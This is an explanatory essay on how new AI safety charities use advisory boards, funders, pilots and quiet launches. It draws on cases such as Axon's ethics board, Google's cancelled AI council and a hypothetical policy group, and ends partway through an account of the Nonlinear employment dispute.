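The directors or trustees on a governing board are legally responsible for the organisation and can usually dismiss the chief executive. Members of an advisory board can only complain or resign if the founder ignores their advice.

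A governing board's legal power has limits too. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, staff protested, Altman returned, and some of the directors who had voted against him had to leave the board. Still, a charity that wants to be better run has good reason to start with its governing board. The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did so when it was trying to become more professional. Its *Strategic Plan* (2011) called for five independent board members, audited accounts, and policies on conflicts of interest and whistleblowing, but assigned no tasks to the institute's advisers.

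### What famous names brought the early institutes

*Singularity Institute* (2011), a blog's copy of an encyclopaedia entry, names four advisers to the institute, including Nick Bostrom, the PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel and Aubrey de Grey, who studies ageing. Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* lists de Grey as a member of eight scientific advisory boards, so he can't have had much time for each.

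When Luke Muehlhauser became the institute's executive director, he phoned the advisers. Most were pleased to hear from him and said that nobody from the institute had ever asked them for advice. Muehlhauser told this story in a comment under Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a long critique from 2012. He had some reason to make his predecessors look bad, but the story was also embarrassing for his own employer, which makes it easier to believe.

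The names did little to persuade Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell. When Karnofsky (2011) interviewed the institute's staff, he told them that many impressive people had loose connections with the institute but few explicitly endorsed its mission or its ability to carry it out. A year later, he wrote that people had pointed him to Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil as impressive supporters. He had found no public statement in which either agreed with the institute's specific views, and their talks gave him the impression that they disagreed. Thiel also supplied $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 that the institute raised in a year, though it is unclear whether his advisory role led to his giving or resulted from it.

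The founders of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats to human survival, filled its board with highly respected people "to counter any perception of flakiness", according to co-founder Huw Price, a philosopher, in *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (Hebden, 2015). This worked on some journalists. The South China Morning Post called the calibre of the advisers "testament to how seriously the issue is being taken". The Independent's *Stephen Hawking's on the team* led with Hawking when the centre was still a loose coalition of scholars looking for money, but its headline also asked why the team had no Bruce Willis.

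Price believed that AI risk had become a much more mainstream topic in two years, partly thanks to the centre. He may have been right, but the founders of DeepMind were voicing similar worries by then, so it is hard to say how much the board contributed. The centre's executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, told Hebden it was a misconception that a university simply gives money to a centre with famous people. He had to raise money from grants and individual donors. The centre expected its first three postdoctoral researchers in the summer of 2015, three years after its website appeared.

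Three of these advisers, Hawking, Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell, joined the physicist Frank Wilczek in publicly calling for more research on the risks of AI (Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy, 2014). Russell was also to guide researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk on how to develop advanced AI safely, according to the centre's *Advisory Board additions*. When the centre welcomed Elon Musk to the same board, it described his career but mentioned no duties.

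Tegmark's own organisation, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), had an even more glamorous board. An announcement by the Future of Humanity Institute listed the actor Alan Alda among the board members who would appear at FLI's opening event in 2014. The Register's *Hawking and friends* (2015) covered FLI's first open letter on AI under the names of Hawking and Musk. Both sat on FLI's scientific advisory board with Morgan Freeman, although volunteers still ran the organisation. The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising*, which reported Musk's donation to FLI, cited Hawking and Freeman as evidence that the institute wasn't just a "social club for rich weirdos".

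Unlike Freeman, Francesca Rossi could have helped the institute decide which AI research deserved that money, though her name was less useful to reporters than his. She was a professor of computer science and president of a leading international AI conference when she joined the board. Future of Life Institute's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015) announced her appointment in the same month that the institute opened applications for research grants.

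Famous advisers can also make trouble more newsworthy. In January 2023 the Future of Life Institute was criticised for sending a letter of intent about a grant to a foundation linked to *Nya Dagbladet*, a Swedish newspaper that critics call far-right. Press coverage mentioned that Musk was an adviser and donor. The institute's *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal* (2023) replied that the proposal was one of scores of applications and had been turned down.

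All three institutes got some mixture of publicity and money from their advisers. There is no public sign that any of these boards stopped a bad plan, though good private advice would leave few traces. The Future of Life Institute says in its current *Frequently Asked Questions* that its policy team and directors decide its policy positions, and doesn't mention advisers.

### Who should sit on the board?

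Founders usually choose their own advisers and tend to pick people who already like the plan. Advisers who think alike also make the same mistakes, so a founder could let someone else choose some of them. Meta, which owns Facebook, used a committee to help choose the first members of its Oversight Board, which rules on disputed posts. A small charity hardly needs a committee, but it could ask a funder or a critic to nominate one or two members.

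A poor choice of members can end a board before it does any work, as happened at Google. Walker (2019) announced eight outside advisers on 26 March in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*. They would meet four times that year to discuss problems such as facial recognition, and Google would publish a report on their discussions. One of them was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

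A group of Google employees demanded that the Heritage Foundation's president be removed from the company's AI council over what they called her "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" views, according to *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with 'Anti-LGBTQ' Views Off A.I. Council* (Kowitt, 2019). Google had presented her as a policy expert with experience at every level of government, and said it wanted diverse perspectives. Nearly 2,500 employees and more than 300 outsiders signed the petition against her, according to Common Dreams' *Worker Power Wins* (2019). Time reports that another person declined a place on the council within a week. Google cancelled the council on 4 April, saying it couldn't work as intended "in the current environment".

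The employees did not want Google to honour James with a public seat. They can't have been objecting to her advice, because the council had not given any. Since a public seat honours the adviser as well as the organisation, it is awkward to appoint critics, who are the people most likely to see what a founder has missed. An AI safety charity might learn a lot from an AI ethics researcher who thinks that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. But her colleagues may resent her for joining, and the invitation may upset the charity's supporters.

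The founder can avoid most of this by paying the critic to review a plan in private. She would get the critic's advice without being able to list the critic's name, whereas the Singularity Institute had its advisers' names without their advice. If she wants the critic on a public board, she should at least ask her staff what they think before announcing it.

Boards at AI companies have had between 5 and 22 members. The Lifeboat Foundation (2011), a charity concerned with threats to human survival, announced its 1,500th adviser. It argued that most advisory boards are too small to do much more than advise, whereas its own members had also written reports, donated money and commented on work ranging from web design to grant proposals. Some probably had, but a half-hour call with each adviser once a year would take 750 hours, or more than four months of full-time work. A founder with four staff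 would do better with five advisers who answer their email, even if they are unknown outside the field.

### What should advisers see, and when?

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had an AI ethics board with rules about consultation and members who took the work seriously. In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against a trial of Tasers mounted on drones or robots, according to the Policing Project at New York University. Soon afterwards a gunman killed children and teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Within about a week, Axon announced that it would develop the weapon for schools and other places at risk of mass shootings, a use the board had never evaluated.

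The board's chair, Barry Friedman, told The Markup that he had "begged" Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, not to go public with plans for a Taser drone without consulting the board, as its operating principles required (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023). Nine of the twelve members resigned. Smith called it unfortunate that they had left before Axon could hear or address their technical questions, and said the company would keep looking for people to challenge its thinking (Fronteras Desk, *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*).

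In Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the nine members who resigned said that for a time they had seen their influence in some of Axon's decisions. But Axon did not meet its duty to consult the board when its chief executive was in a hurry, even though that is when a company most needs someone to slow it down.

A charity can write down in advance which plans must go to its advisers. The list might include public campaigns, approaches to legislators, new grant programmes and anything that could reveal dangerous information. It shouldn't include every newsletter, or the advisers will stop reading. They need to see a plan before the founder has promised money or spoken to reporters, because after that she will find it much easier to accept a change of wording than a warning to stop.

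OpenAI's advisers faced a similar problem. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) announced a group to advise the company, ask questions and help define healthy use of its products. Hours later, Altman announced a mode for erotic conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* says that all eight advisers reportedly warned against the mode because users could become emotionally dependent and children would get access to it. OpenAI kept developing it. At one point, the company's age check mistook about 12% of underage users for adults.

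In March 2026 OpenAI postponed the launch indefinitely, citing other priorities, internal concerns and technical problems. The advisers may have contributed to those concerns, but the company's explanation doesn't show whether they did. OpenAI had never promised to follow their advice, and its *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* said the company "remains accountable for the choices we make".

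Written advice at least lets people check later what the advisers foresaw and whether the organisation listened. Publishing the advice puts more pressure on the organisation, but advisers may become guarded, and a founder may stop showing them half-formed ideas. Axon's board members did not publicly explain their 8–4 vote until after they had resigned. A small charity could keep the advice private but publish a yearly note on how often the board met, what kinds of plans it reviewed and how often the charity rejected its advice.

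### Should advisers be able to stop a project?

Axon went ahead despite an 8–4 vote against its plan, then halted the plan after nine people resigned in public. The resignations may not have been decisive, since others were also criticising the idea, and Axon later bought a maker of military drones. But they suggest that an adviser's reputation can give her leverage, because an organisation that relies more on her name loses more if she resigns. Newspapers would ignore a resignation from an unknown start-up's board, but its funders would probably want to know the reason.

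Companies can give outsiders firmer powers. Meta is bound by contract to follow the Oversight Board's rulings on content, though the usual remedy for a broken contract is compensation rather than an order to comply. Anthropic created a special class of shares that lets an outside trust elect some of its directors, and eventually most of them. A charity has no shares to give, but it could write a veto for its advisers into its own rules. Its trustees would still be responsible for the results.

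Giving each adviser a veto would also bring back the bureaucrat's curse, so a right to delay is safer. If three advisers expect serious harm, for instance, the project could wait until the governing board has read their objections and answered them in writing. The objections would then reach people who can overrule the founder, but the most pessimistic adviser could not block the project alone. This might take months at a large company, but the directors of a four-person charity could meet the same week.

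### Who pays the advisers?

Axon paid each adviser $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for every meeting attended, or $15,000 for someone who went to both regular meetings. Members of Meta's Oversight Board reportedly earn six-figure salaries for part-time work. Few young charities could afford either. Unpaid advisers are more independent in one sense, since they have no fee to lose, but they have little reason to spend hours reading a long plan. Meta funds its board several years ahead so that it can't easily punish an unwelcome decision. A charity could do something similar on a small scale by promising advisers a fixed fee for the year, whatever they advise.

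In AI safety, shared donors are probably a bigger problem than fees. An adviser whose own institute depends on the same foundation may not want to tell the foundation that funding the new charity was a mistake. Since the field has so few large funders, a charity that excluded everyone with such ties would rule out most specialists. It can instead disclose the ties and add an adviser who has none, such as a retired official.

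Profit and secrecy are bigger problems for a company's advisers, who may have to argue against a lucrative product using only the information the company chooses to give them. An adviser to a four-person charity can learn most of what matters in an afternoon, but is more likely to find it hard to criticise the idea because the founder is a friend who has given up a good job for it.

### Do advisory boards prevent failures?

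There is very little evidence that advisory boards reduce reputational risk, in charities or in start-ups. The cases at Google, Axon and OpenAI concern large companies, and they made the news because something went wrong. If a board quietly talked a founder out of a foolish campaign, no journalist would hear of it. A simple comparison of organisations with and without boards wouldn't show whether boards help, because careful founders are more likely to appoint advisers and might have avoided trouble anyway.

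Muehlhauser had never managed anything before he took over the Singularity Institute. He said he solved almost every problem by reading what experts recommended, asking people who had solved it before, and doing what they said. One of the books he recommended was *Nonprofit Kit for Dummies*. His experience suggests that a young charity can get much of the expertise it lacks very cheaply, without famous advisers.

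### Telling a working board from a list of names

A donor can repeat Muehlhauser's test by phoning two or three advisers and asking when the organisation last asked for their opinion. The donor can also ask the founder for an example of a plan that changed because of the board's advice, and when the advisers first saw that plan. A founder with a working board should be able to answer easily, even if she has to leave out confidential details.

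People without that kind of access have to rely on weaker signs:

- The website says what each adviser does, as the Cambridge centre did for Russell but not for Musk.
- The advisers have publicly endorsed the organisation's particular claims, which is what Karnofsky looked for from Thiel and Kurzweil.
- At least one of them has disagreed with the organisation in public and is still on the board.
- The organisation discloses fees and shared funders.
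- The advisers don't sit on so many other boards that they could hardly have time for this one.

An endorsement is worth more if the endorser checked the arguments first. The Singularity Institute's staff told Karnofsky that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to their ideas. He found none and became a donor. Some organisations without an advisory board may be getting equally careful scrutiny from people who prefer not to be named publicly.

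## How do founders launch cautiously?

Most precautions at a launch delay the moment when many people form an opinion of the organisation. This lets the founder find policy mistakes in private drafts, where they are quick to correct. Once she has repeated a mistake to a newspaper and many legislators, some readers and legislators will never see the correction. The precautions all take time, though, and a bill may pass while she is still preparing.

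In a hypothetical group of three, Ruth spent four years as an aide in a state legislature, Daniel has tested AI models at a safety organisation for two years, and Ines has just finished her degree. In January 2027 they decide to write a report urging their state to make AI companies report serious incidents, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's network.

### Before starting

80,000 Hours recommends working in an area for at least one to three years before leading a project, ideally at an established organisation that can supervise newcomers. Technical areas may take longer. During this time, a founder learns the main disagreements in the area and meets the people she will later ask for advice. 80,000 Hours makes an exception for emergencies such as COVID-19, when some people who could help had no time to train first.

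Getting experience first delays the founder's own project by a year or more. It can also be the wrong kind of experience, since two years among AI researchers teach little about how a legislature works. Ines had the idea for the report and hoped to lead it, but the main risk is annoying legislators, so the three agree that Ruth will be in charge.

If nobody is doing something that looks useful, earlier attempts may have failed, or experienced people may see a flaw that a newcomer can't. In February Ruth phones five people who work on AI policy. One shelved a similar report because the companies wouldn't share their records, and another is already writing about federal law. Ruth's group therefore drops its plan to rank companies by number of incidents and decides not to cover federal law.

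Founders delay announcing their projects because an announcement can deter other people from starting similar ones, even if the announced project never happens. 80,000 Hours has heard from several people who decided not to start a local effective altruism group because one already existed, but the existing group then became inactive.

In March the three send a one-page plan to eight people, including a lawyer at an AI company and two people who think the field exaggerates the danger. They ask only what harm the report could do. Two of the eight expect serious harm. A security researcher warns that publishing incidents immediately would reveal flaws before anyone had fixed them, and a former legislator says that one chapter insults a company whose support the bill will need. The group adds a delay before publication and cuts the chapter, which satisfies both. The group would have stopped if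 both had still expected serious harm, because they made up a quarter of the people consulted.

This step often fails because the founder has already resigned from her job or promised the report to someone, so she treats every objection as a request for different wording.

### What funders catch

Applying for money gives a founder another review, from people who have seen similar projects and can refuse to pay. Some AI safety funders explicitly check whether a project could do harm, including the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), which managers of the Long-Term Future Fund set up in 2023. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* says that a venture capitalist can usually lose only the money invested, whereas a bad grant can be "actively harmful". The fund therefore tries to screen out projects with a high enough chance of doing great damage. It is especially worried about work that speeds up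 AI or makes a dangerous company look safe. It also tries to avoid people who might commit academic fraud or create a hostile environment, but it doesn't list a poor first impression on officials among its main concerns.

From 2017, the Long-Term Future Fund made small grants to early-stage projects. According to the fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, one manager investigated each application and scored it from −5 to +5, and others could add scores. The fund approved a grant if the average score passed a threshold, which was 2.9 in 2023 and between 2.0 and 2.5 earlier.

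The threshold was an average score of 2.9, so one manager who expected terrible harm could almost veto an application. If she gave −5 and three colleagues gave the maximum of +5, the average was 2.5 and the application failed. It took four colleagues at +5 to outvote her. An application that everyone scored at 2 also failed, although nobody thought it harmful, so a rejected founder couldn't tell whether her project had been judged dangerous or only mildly useful.

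*Select examples of adverse selection* explains why the Long-Term Future Fund kept its reasons for rejecting projects private. Its judgements were subjective, and publishing them might have led other funders to copy them. Public criticism might also have discouraged good applicants. But other funders often didn't think to ask whether the fund had already turned a project down, and many of the rejected projects found money elsewhere. When funders don't talk to each other, a harmful project can get funded if just one of them is too optimistic about it.

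The volume of applications also limits how closely funders can examine each one. *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund* reports that the fund received 878 applications between March 2022 and March 2023, about seventeen a week. The fund approved 263 of them, and most of its managers had other jobs.

Screening can also make a funder too timid. *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund* objects to the higher bar that staff admitted to setting for policy work. It lists explanations that applicants had reportedly received, including an anonymous veto and a worry that a new group might succeed and then be hard to shut down. The critic concedes that the evidence is circumstantial and that the rejected projects may have been harmful. A higher bar is defensible because first impressions matter so much in policy, but applicants can't fix a problem unless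 someone tells them what it is.

In April Ruth's group applies to two funds. The first turns it down. Ruth asks only whether the fund expected harm or just little benefit, which is easier to answer than a request for full reasons. The fund says the proposal didn't name anyone who would use the report. Ruth adds the members of the relevant committee as intended users and tells the second fund about the rejection. The second fund grants $90,000 for six months from June, with a review after three months.

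### What incubators add

An incubator helps people start organisations, usually by finding them co-founders, advisers and early donors. The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project tested whether an incubator could work for projects meant to improve the long-run future. It ran from April 2020 to May 2021 with money from Open Philanthropy. More than 250 people answered its survey, but fewer than 25 had a strong record in both longtermism and starting organisations.

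Ten people joined its part-time fellowship in the autumn of 2020. At the end, five teams applied for up to $100,000 each. A panel of funders rejected two and made offers to three, but only one person took the money and pursued a project. The staff later thought that their enthusiasm for the fellows had kept them from noticing gaps in the fellows' expertise. Any incubator that wants its founders to succeed has this weakness, and the separate panel partly corrected for it.

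Funders told the project that they would rather fund a risky idea for a few months, with frequent reviews, than commit to several years up front. They were more willing to back founders who understood the risks, had advisers they trusted, and tried out risky steps on a small, temporary scale. The project's staff concluded that an incubator has to judge ideas itself, even if it consults experts, because the same idea may be safe with one founder and harmful with another.

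An1lam, a commenter on the project's conclusions, called the worry about downside risk "real but overblown". Bostrom had never founded an institute before the Future of Humanity Institute, so requiring experience in both longtermism and entrepreneurship might have excluded him. An1lam thought funders should aim for a set of projects that does good on average, rather than refuse every project that might do harm. Jade Leung, one of the project's founders, replied that she wanted founders to think carefully about the risks and reduce them, but would still support a risky project if its expected value was high. Another commenter cared less about preventing all damage than about being able to shut down a harmful project, and said that funders have more influence over founders they work with closely.

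The two sides disagree less than they seem to. An1lam's rule works if a failed project harms only itself, because nine successes can then outweigh one failure. It works less well if one failure makes officials unwilling to meet the other nine projects.

Catalyze Impact incubates only AI safety organisations. Its *AI Safety Research Organization Incubator Pilot Program* set out the original plan in 2023. Staff would make a first selection, looking for a clear path to impact and room to grow, and a panel of experts "with diverse opinions" would then judge how promising each proposal was. The plan listed one way a new organisation might make AI more dangerous, by speeding up work on AI capabilities, and proposed legal charters and careful choice of investors to prevent this. It did not list reputational damage to other organisations as a risk.

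By the 2024 programme, Catalyze had added a second test. Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Incubation Program Applications Open* describes an online phase in which participants tried working together on small projects. Catalyze then assessed each pair before inviting them to London for the second phase. It looked for people who changed their minds when they learned something new, and wanted even non-technical founders to know the basics of AI safety. Watching people work for several weeks probably reveals carelessness better than an application form. More recently, Catalyze Impact's *Catalyze is hiring* advertised for someone to lead the "identification and selection of exceptional founders" as one of its first employees. The choice of founders may therefore depend heavily on that person's judgement.

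Other programmes put speed first. BlueDot tells applicants to its *Incubator Week* that they don't need a polished idea, and offers up to $200,000 within two weeks of a successful pitch. That speed could suit a software tool, which its makers can withdraw if it doesn't work, but a group that plans to lobby a legislature would have very little time to ask anyone what might go wrong.

### Trying it on a few people

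A pilot is a small version of a project that shows whether the full version is worth running. Catalyze Impact ran one, partly out of necessity. It first asked for $635,000 to bring together up to 20 people, but by 2024 it had raised about $130,000. In the meantime it had tried cheaper projects, including a one-week design sprint with a new organisation and a dinner for about 25 possible founders. The pilot ran from November 2024 to February 2025, and Catalyze lists eleven organisations that took part.

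Catalyze Impact published its measures of success in advance, which makes it harder to present any result as a success afterwards. One target was for at least 30% of the new organisations to raise more than $1 million each within a year. The three organisations it later chose as examples had early funding of about $190,000, $110,000 and $15,000. On average, participants estimated that the programme had put them eleven months ahead. None of the measures would have detected harm to anyone outside the programme.

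Pilots can also be too small. Coordinal Research, the organisation with $110,000, has since wound down. One of its founders came to suspect that too small a grant may do more harm than good, because it keeps people trying without letting them finish. Founders can avoid this by choosing a trial they can afford to finish, even if it answers only one question.

In June, Ruth's group shows a four-page summary of its report to five legislative aides. The group has already agreed to drop the report if two of them say it makes them less willing to meet AI safety groups. None of them says this, but Ruth knows three of the aides, who might just be polite, so the group pays more attention to the other two. One of those two thinks "incident" includes every wrong answer from a chatbot, which would create too much paperwork for small businesses. Two of the aides Ruth knows turn out to have read it the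 same way. The group spends July writing a better definition.

The three haven't founded a charity yet. They work under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives a project's money and takes legal responsibility for it. *Founder Toolkit* lists several, including one that offers new projects a temporary home while they test their ideas. The Safe AI Forum, which organises international meetings on AI safety, began this way inside the research organisation FAR.AI. *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) announced the forum's independence.

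A sponsor can stop a bad project early, and the founders have less to dismantle if they give up. But the sponsor shares the project's risks and may restrict what it does. The Long-Term Future Fund, for example, operated within the Centre for Effective Altruism. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* recounts how some of the fund's most promising grants created legal or reputational risks for the centre, so over time the fund's head began to rule out grants the centre would find difficult.

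### A quiet launch

In a soft launch, an organisation opens to a small audience with little publicity. ARM Fund's *Introducing the AI Risk Mitigation Fund* (2023) announced one on 27 December. The managers had wanted to finish their preparations first, but opened early so that American donors could give before the tax year ended. They invited readers to tell friends in person or on private social media, and asked them not to link to the site publicly until more details were final.

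The soft launch was a compromise between caution and a deadline. It depended on readers' goodwill, because anyone could have posted the link. It also involved experienced grantmakers and senior advisers, so it is weak evidence about what would happen to beginners.

*Reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI*, an undated later version of the ARM Fund's home page, reports that the fund was supporting projects and preparing detailed announcements of its grants. In the meantime, the page displayed grants that the team had made for the Long-Term Future Fund. By 2026 the ARM Fund was contributing to a joint funding round worth $15 million to $25 million. Nobody can tell whether the quiet start prevented any damage. It may have made the fund harder for donors to find, and those who did find it could not yet read about its own grants.

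In 2026 the Long-Term Future Fund closed, and EA Funds, the part of the Centre for Effective Altruism that had housed it, opened the Transformative AI Fund. The new fund launched publicly and asked for donations and applications on the first day, but it was cautious in its claims. It would not promise response times until it could "stand behind them", warned that the first few months would be bumpy, and asked people to judge it by its quarterly reports, the first of which it expected to publish before the end of the year. It started with about $1 million and planned to keep most grants below $150,000.

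EA Funds also wanted to move quickly because it expected a great deal of new money for AI safety and thought the field had too few organisations to use it well. A pilot often depends on a first grant of $25,000, and a founder who waits months for one may take a secure job instead. EA Funds therefore moved fast on small sums, which seems right for a pilot but doesn't help with an irreversible step that costs almost nothing, such as sending an angry letter to a minister.

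Some founders choose publicity. In January 2026 a former head of policy at OpenAI launched AVERI, a think tank that calls for independent safety audits of advanced AI, with coverage in Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). AVERI wanted to influence public standards, which is hard to do quietly, and its founder had experience that a new graduate lacks. He also limited AVERI's role by saying that it would not carry out audits itself, so it won't earn fees from the audits it recommends.

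Ruth's group sends its full draft to twenty readers on 6 September 2027. On the first page, the group labels it a draft and lists what it is unsure about, so a leak would do little harm. A company lawyer finds that the draft counts one break-in twice, and Daniel corrects the error the same day.

Then the committee announces its only hearing of the year, for 14 September. If the group waits for every comment, it will miss the hearing. Ruth testifies about the two findings that outside readers have already checked and tells the committee that the rest is still under review. Because of the soft launch, the group loses the chance to present its main recommendation. A bolder group might have been right to accept the risk of presenting it before the review was finished.

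### Names and headlines

A name is hard to change once people use it. 80,000 Hours thinks it would struggle to abandon the term "effective altruism" even if it wanted to. A grand name also implies authority that a new organisation hasn't earned. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers worried about this when they left, so they did not pass the fund's name to an entirely new team. The fund's reputation mostly reflected their own judgement, and a new team would not have earned it.

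Ruth's three-person group rejects the name "National Institute for AI Safety" and calls itself the AI Incident Reporting Project. The modest name makes reporters less likely to assume that the group speaks for the whole field. But some donors and officials may be less likely to reply, and the name would no longer fit if the group took up another subject.

Press coverage brings more attention than most other methods, but reporters shorten a message, and readers shorten it again. Before publishing, Ines gives the report to her aunt and asks her to sum it up in one sentence. Her aunt says, "The state is hiding AI attacks." The report doesn't claim this, so Ines rewrites the title and the opening page. On 8 November the group publishes the report, emails the committee and briefs two reporters who cover the legislature. It turns down a national television programme because Ruth can't yet answer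 questions about other states.

### The first year

Growth is hard to reverse because shrinking means firing people. 80,000 Hours expects founders to overestimate the value of growth because its benefits are easier to see than the strain on managers. AVERI aimed to raise $13 million for 14 staff over two years and had raised $7.5 million by its launch. If it had hired all 14 at once, that money would have lasted about 14 months. A commenter on *AI Safety Research Organization Incubation Program*, an earlier call for people interested in Catalyze's plans, argued that it is much better to build a great organisation slowly than a mediocre one quickly. The commenter also thought it harmful to expect a new group to have a complete plan within a few months.

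In January 2028 a donor offers Ruth's group $1 million to repeat the report in ten states, which would require hiring eight people. The group instead asks for $200,000 to work in two states, and hires a former aide who knows one of them. The other eight states may pass worse laws as a result.

Founders need written terms on pay and conduct before anyone starts work, even among friends. Ruth, Daniel and Ines signed theirs in May 2027. The agreement covers each person's salary and hours, who owns the research, and what happens if one of them leaves. It forbids romantic relationships between managers and the people they manage. Complaints about Ruth go to a named person at the fiscal sponsor, because a complaints policy is of little use if only the founder can act on it. The paperwork takes two weeks, and there is a lawyer's fee. 80,000 Hours adds that people become less willing to criticise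 a founder as she succeeds, so she may need rules that limit her power.

The donor owns shares in an AI company, and the group says so on its website and on the first page of each new report. It also tells the new employee before she accepts the job. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, described its governance and its approach to conflicts of interest on its website when it relaunched as a non-profit. AVERI named its funders at its launch. They included the AI Underwriting Company, so a reader can at least ask whether that company would profit from more auditing.

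Disclosure works badly if it covers only the most obvious payment. When the Long-Term Future Fund closed, it sent part of its remaining money through Lightcone Commons, a platform that one of its managers had started. Lightcone waived its 5% fee, which would have come to about $140,000 if all $2.8 million set aside for existing applicants and similar projects had gone through the platform. A reader of the announcement replied that the fee was a smaller problem than the relationships in such a small field, where many grant recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

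### Planning to close

A founder can decide in advance when she would close her organisation, while her pride depends less on continuing. The Long-Term Future Fund's closure was unusually orderly. Its managers set aside about three quarters of the remaining money for existing applicants and similar projects, and about a quarter for the Transformative AI Fund. They shared applications with other funders only if the applicants had agreed, and promised to reply to everyone still waiting.

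Arkose tried to interest experienced machine learning researchers in AI safety. It held calls with 311 people between December 2023 and June 2025. About half gave feedback straight away, and 78% of those said the call had accelerated their involvement. But Arkose ran out of money and had to close. Funders gave it little or no explanation, and it could only guess that they feared clumsy outreach would put senior researchers off. It announced its closure publicly and offered to talk to anyone planning similar work, so people knew that its work was no longer being done.

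In January 2028, before it started work in the two new states, Ruth's group decided to keep three months' pay in reserve and to close at the end of November unless legislators in both states had used its work. By then, legislators in only one state had. Daniel thought the test was too strict and wanted another year, but nobody could name a change that would make legislators in the second state more interested. The group gave its records to a university library, paid the staff until February, and put a notice on its website inviting someone else to take over.

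## What happened to Nonlinear, which promised these precautions?

Nonlinear's founders named expert advisers, consulted people before starting projects and promised to launch cautiously. Two and a half years later, former employees accused them of mistreatment, and the long public dispute that followed had almost nothing to do with the projects.

### The launch

In March 2021, Nonlinear, then called The Nonlinear Fund, announced that it would look for neglected ways to make AI safer and pay people to carry them out. If nobody was working on a good idea, it would advertise for a team or start the project itself. All its funding came from a single donor. Its founders were Kat Woods, who had co-founded several charities, including an incubator for work on poverty and animal welfare, and Emerson Spartz, who had built a digital media company.

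In the risk section of its announcement, Nonlinear said it would spend hundreds of hours evaluating ideas and have a panel of advisers look for dangers that its staff had missed. The first five advisers were Jonas Vollmer, Spencer Greenberg, Alex Zhu, Robert Miles and David Moss. Nonlinear hoped to add people from all the major safety organisations and viewpoints.

The reader who worried that Nonlinear might seem "naive, slapdash, non-expert, or weird" approved of the panel but asked what else it would do to protect other people in the field. Woods replied that she literally lost sleep over the thought of doing more harm than good, and that Nonlinear would be extremely cautious about launching anything, even if an adviser's arguments didn't convince her. The year before, she had asked several experts about a possible project. Many liked it, but some were worried. Their reasons didn't convince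 her, but she dropped the project because they had more experience than she did.

This is better evidence of restraint than a promise, though it comes only from Woods. She didn't say what the project was or how much harm the worried experts expected.

The same announcement advertised for an executive assistant, who could travel with Woods as she moved between the Caribbean and Europe. Readers asked about the founders' expertise, their funding and the size of their grants, but not about what it would be like to work for Woods while travelling with her.

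Nonlinear soon persuaded funders. The EA Forum lists two grants to it from 2022: nearly $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $250,000 from FTX's Future Fund. Most of the disputed events took place that year.

### What the former employees said about pay

Ben Pace (2023) published the allegations that September in *Sharing Information About Nonlinear*. Pace worked for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong. He began asking questions in March that year, after Woods applied to visit an office he managed, along with Emerson's brother Drew, who helped run Nonlinear, and people warned him about them. His article was mainly about Alice and Chloe, his pseudonyms for two people who had lived and travelled with the founders. He told readers at the start that he had searched for negative information and was not giving a balanced picture.

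Nonlinear answered in December with a rebuttal and an appendix of about 200 pages. It said Pace had relied mostly on complaints from two of its 21 employees and had refused to look at evidence it offered him.

Pace alleged that the non-profit had never legally employed Alice or Chloe. Chloe had understood that her pay would be worth about $75,000 a year. She received $1,000 a month in cash, and Emerson Spartz paid for rent, food and travel with his own money, but she didn't believe the total reached the agreed sum. Nonlinear replied that it had explained the arrangement in recorded interviews and a written contract. It valued the package at about $70,000 a year, including $58,000 of travel and living costs.

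Both sides therefore agree about the cash but disagree about what the rest was worth. Someone with a salary of $70,000 can rent a cheap room and save the difference, but she can't save any of the $58,000 if her employers have already spent it on houses and flights they chose. *Effective Aspersions* (2023), a critique of Pace's investigation by a writer from outside the EA movement, says Chloe had no serious grounds to complain about her salary because she had accepted clear terms. But the writer, who sides with Nonlinear on most points, doesn't accept that such benefits are equivalent to pay.

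Alice told Pace that she received no salary for her first five months with the founders, then about $1,000 a month for two months, and about $6,000 after she quit. Nonlinear said it had paid her on time and had let her choose her pay when she asked for cash instead of expenses. It said she chose about $72,000 a year.

These accounts may be compatible, since $72,000 a year is $6,000 a month and the last payment may have been one month at the new rate. Both sides put the total at about $8,000, but they disagree about when Alice's job began. Pace reports that Woods had thought of her as an employee since the end of February 2022, while Emerson Spartz thought she was travelling and collaborating with them by choice, and regarded the money as a gift. According to Pace's summary of Nonlinear's position, which Spartz approved, the founders had "kind-of-technically-hired" her. The founders and Alice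 also disagreed about whether she or Nonlinear would control the project she was building and the money raised for it.

### Living with the founders

The former employees said that they could not live apart from the founders while working for them, and that they became socially and financially dependent on them. Nonlinear replied that Alice had lived and worked elsewhere for two of her four months, and that both employees could invite friends and often did. *Effective Aspersions* puts Alice's time apart at six weeks. On either figure, Pace's statement that the employees were "not able to live apart" was too strong, though they may still have found it hard to get away.

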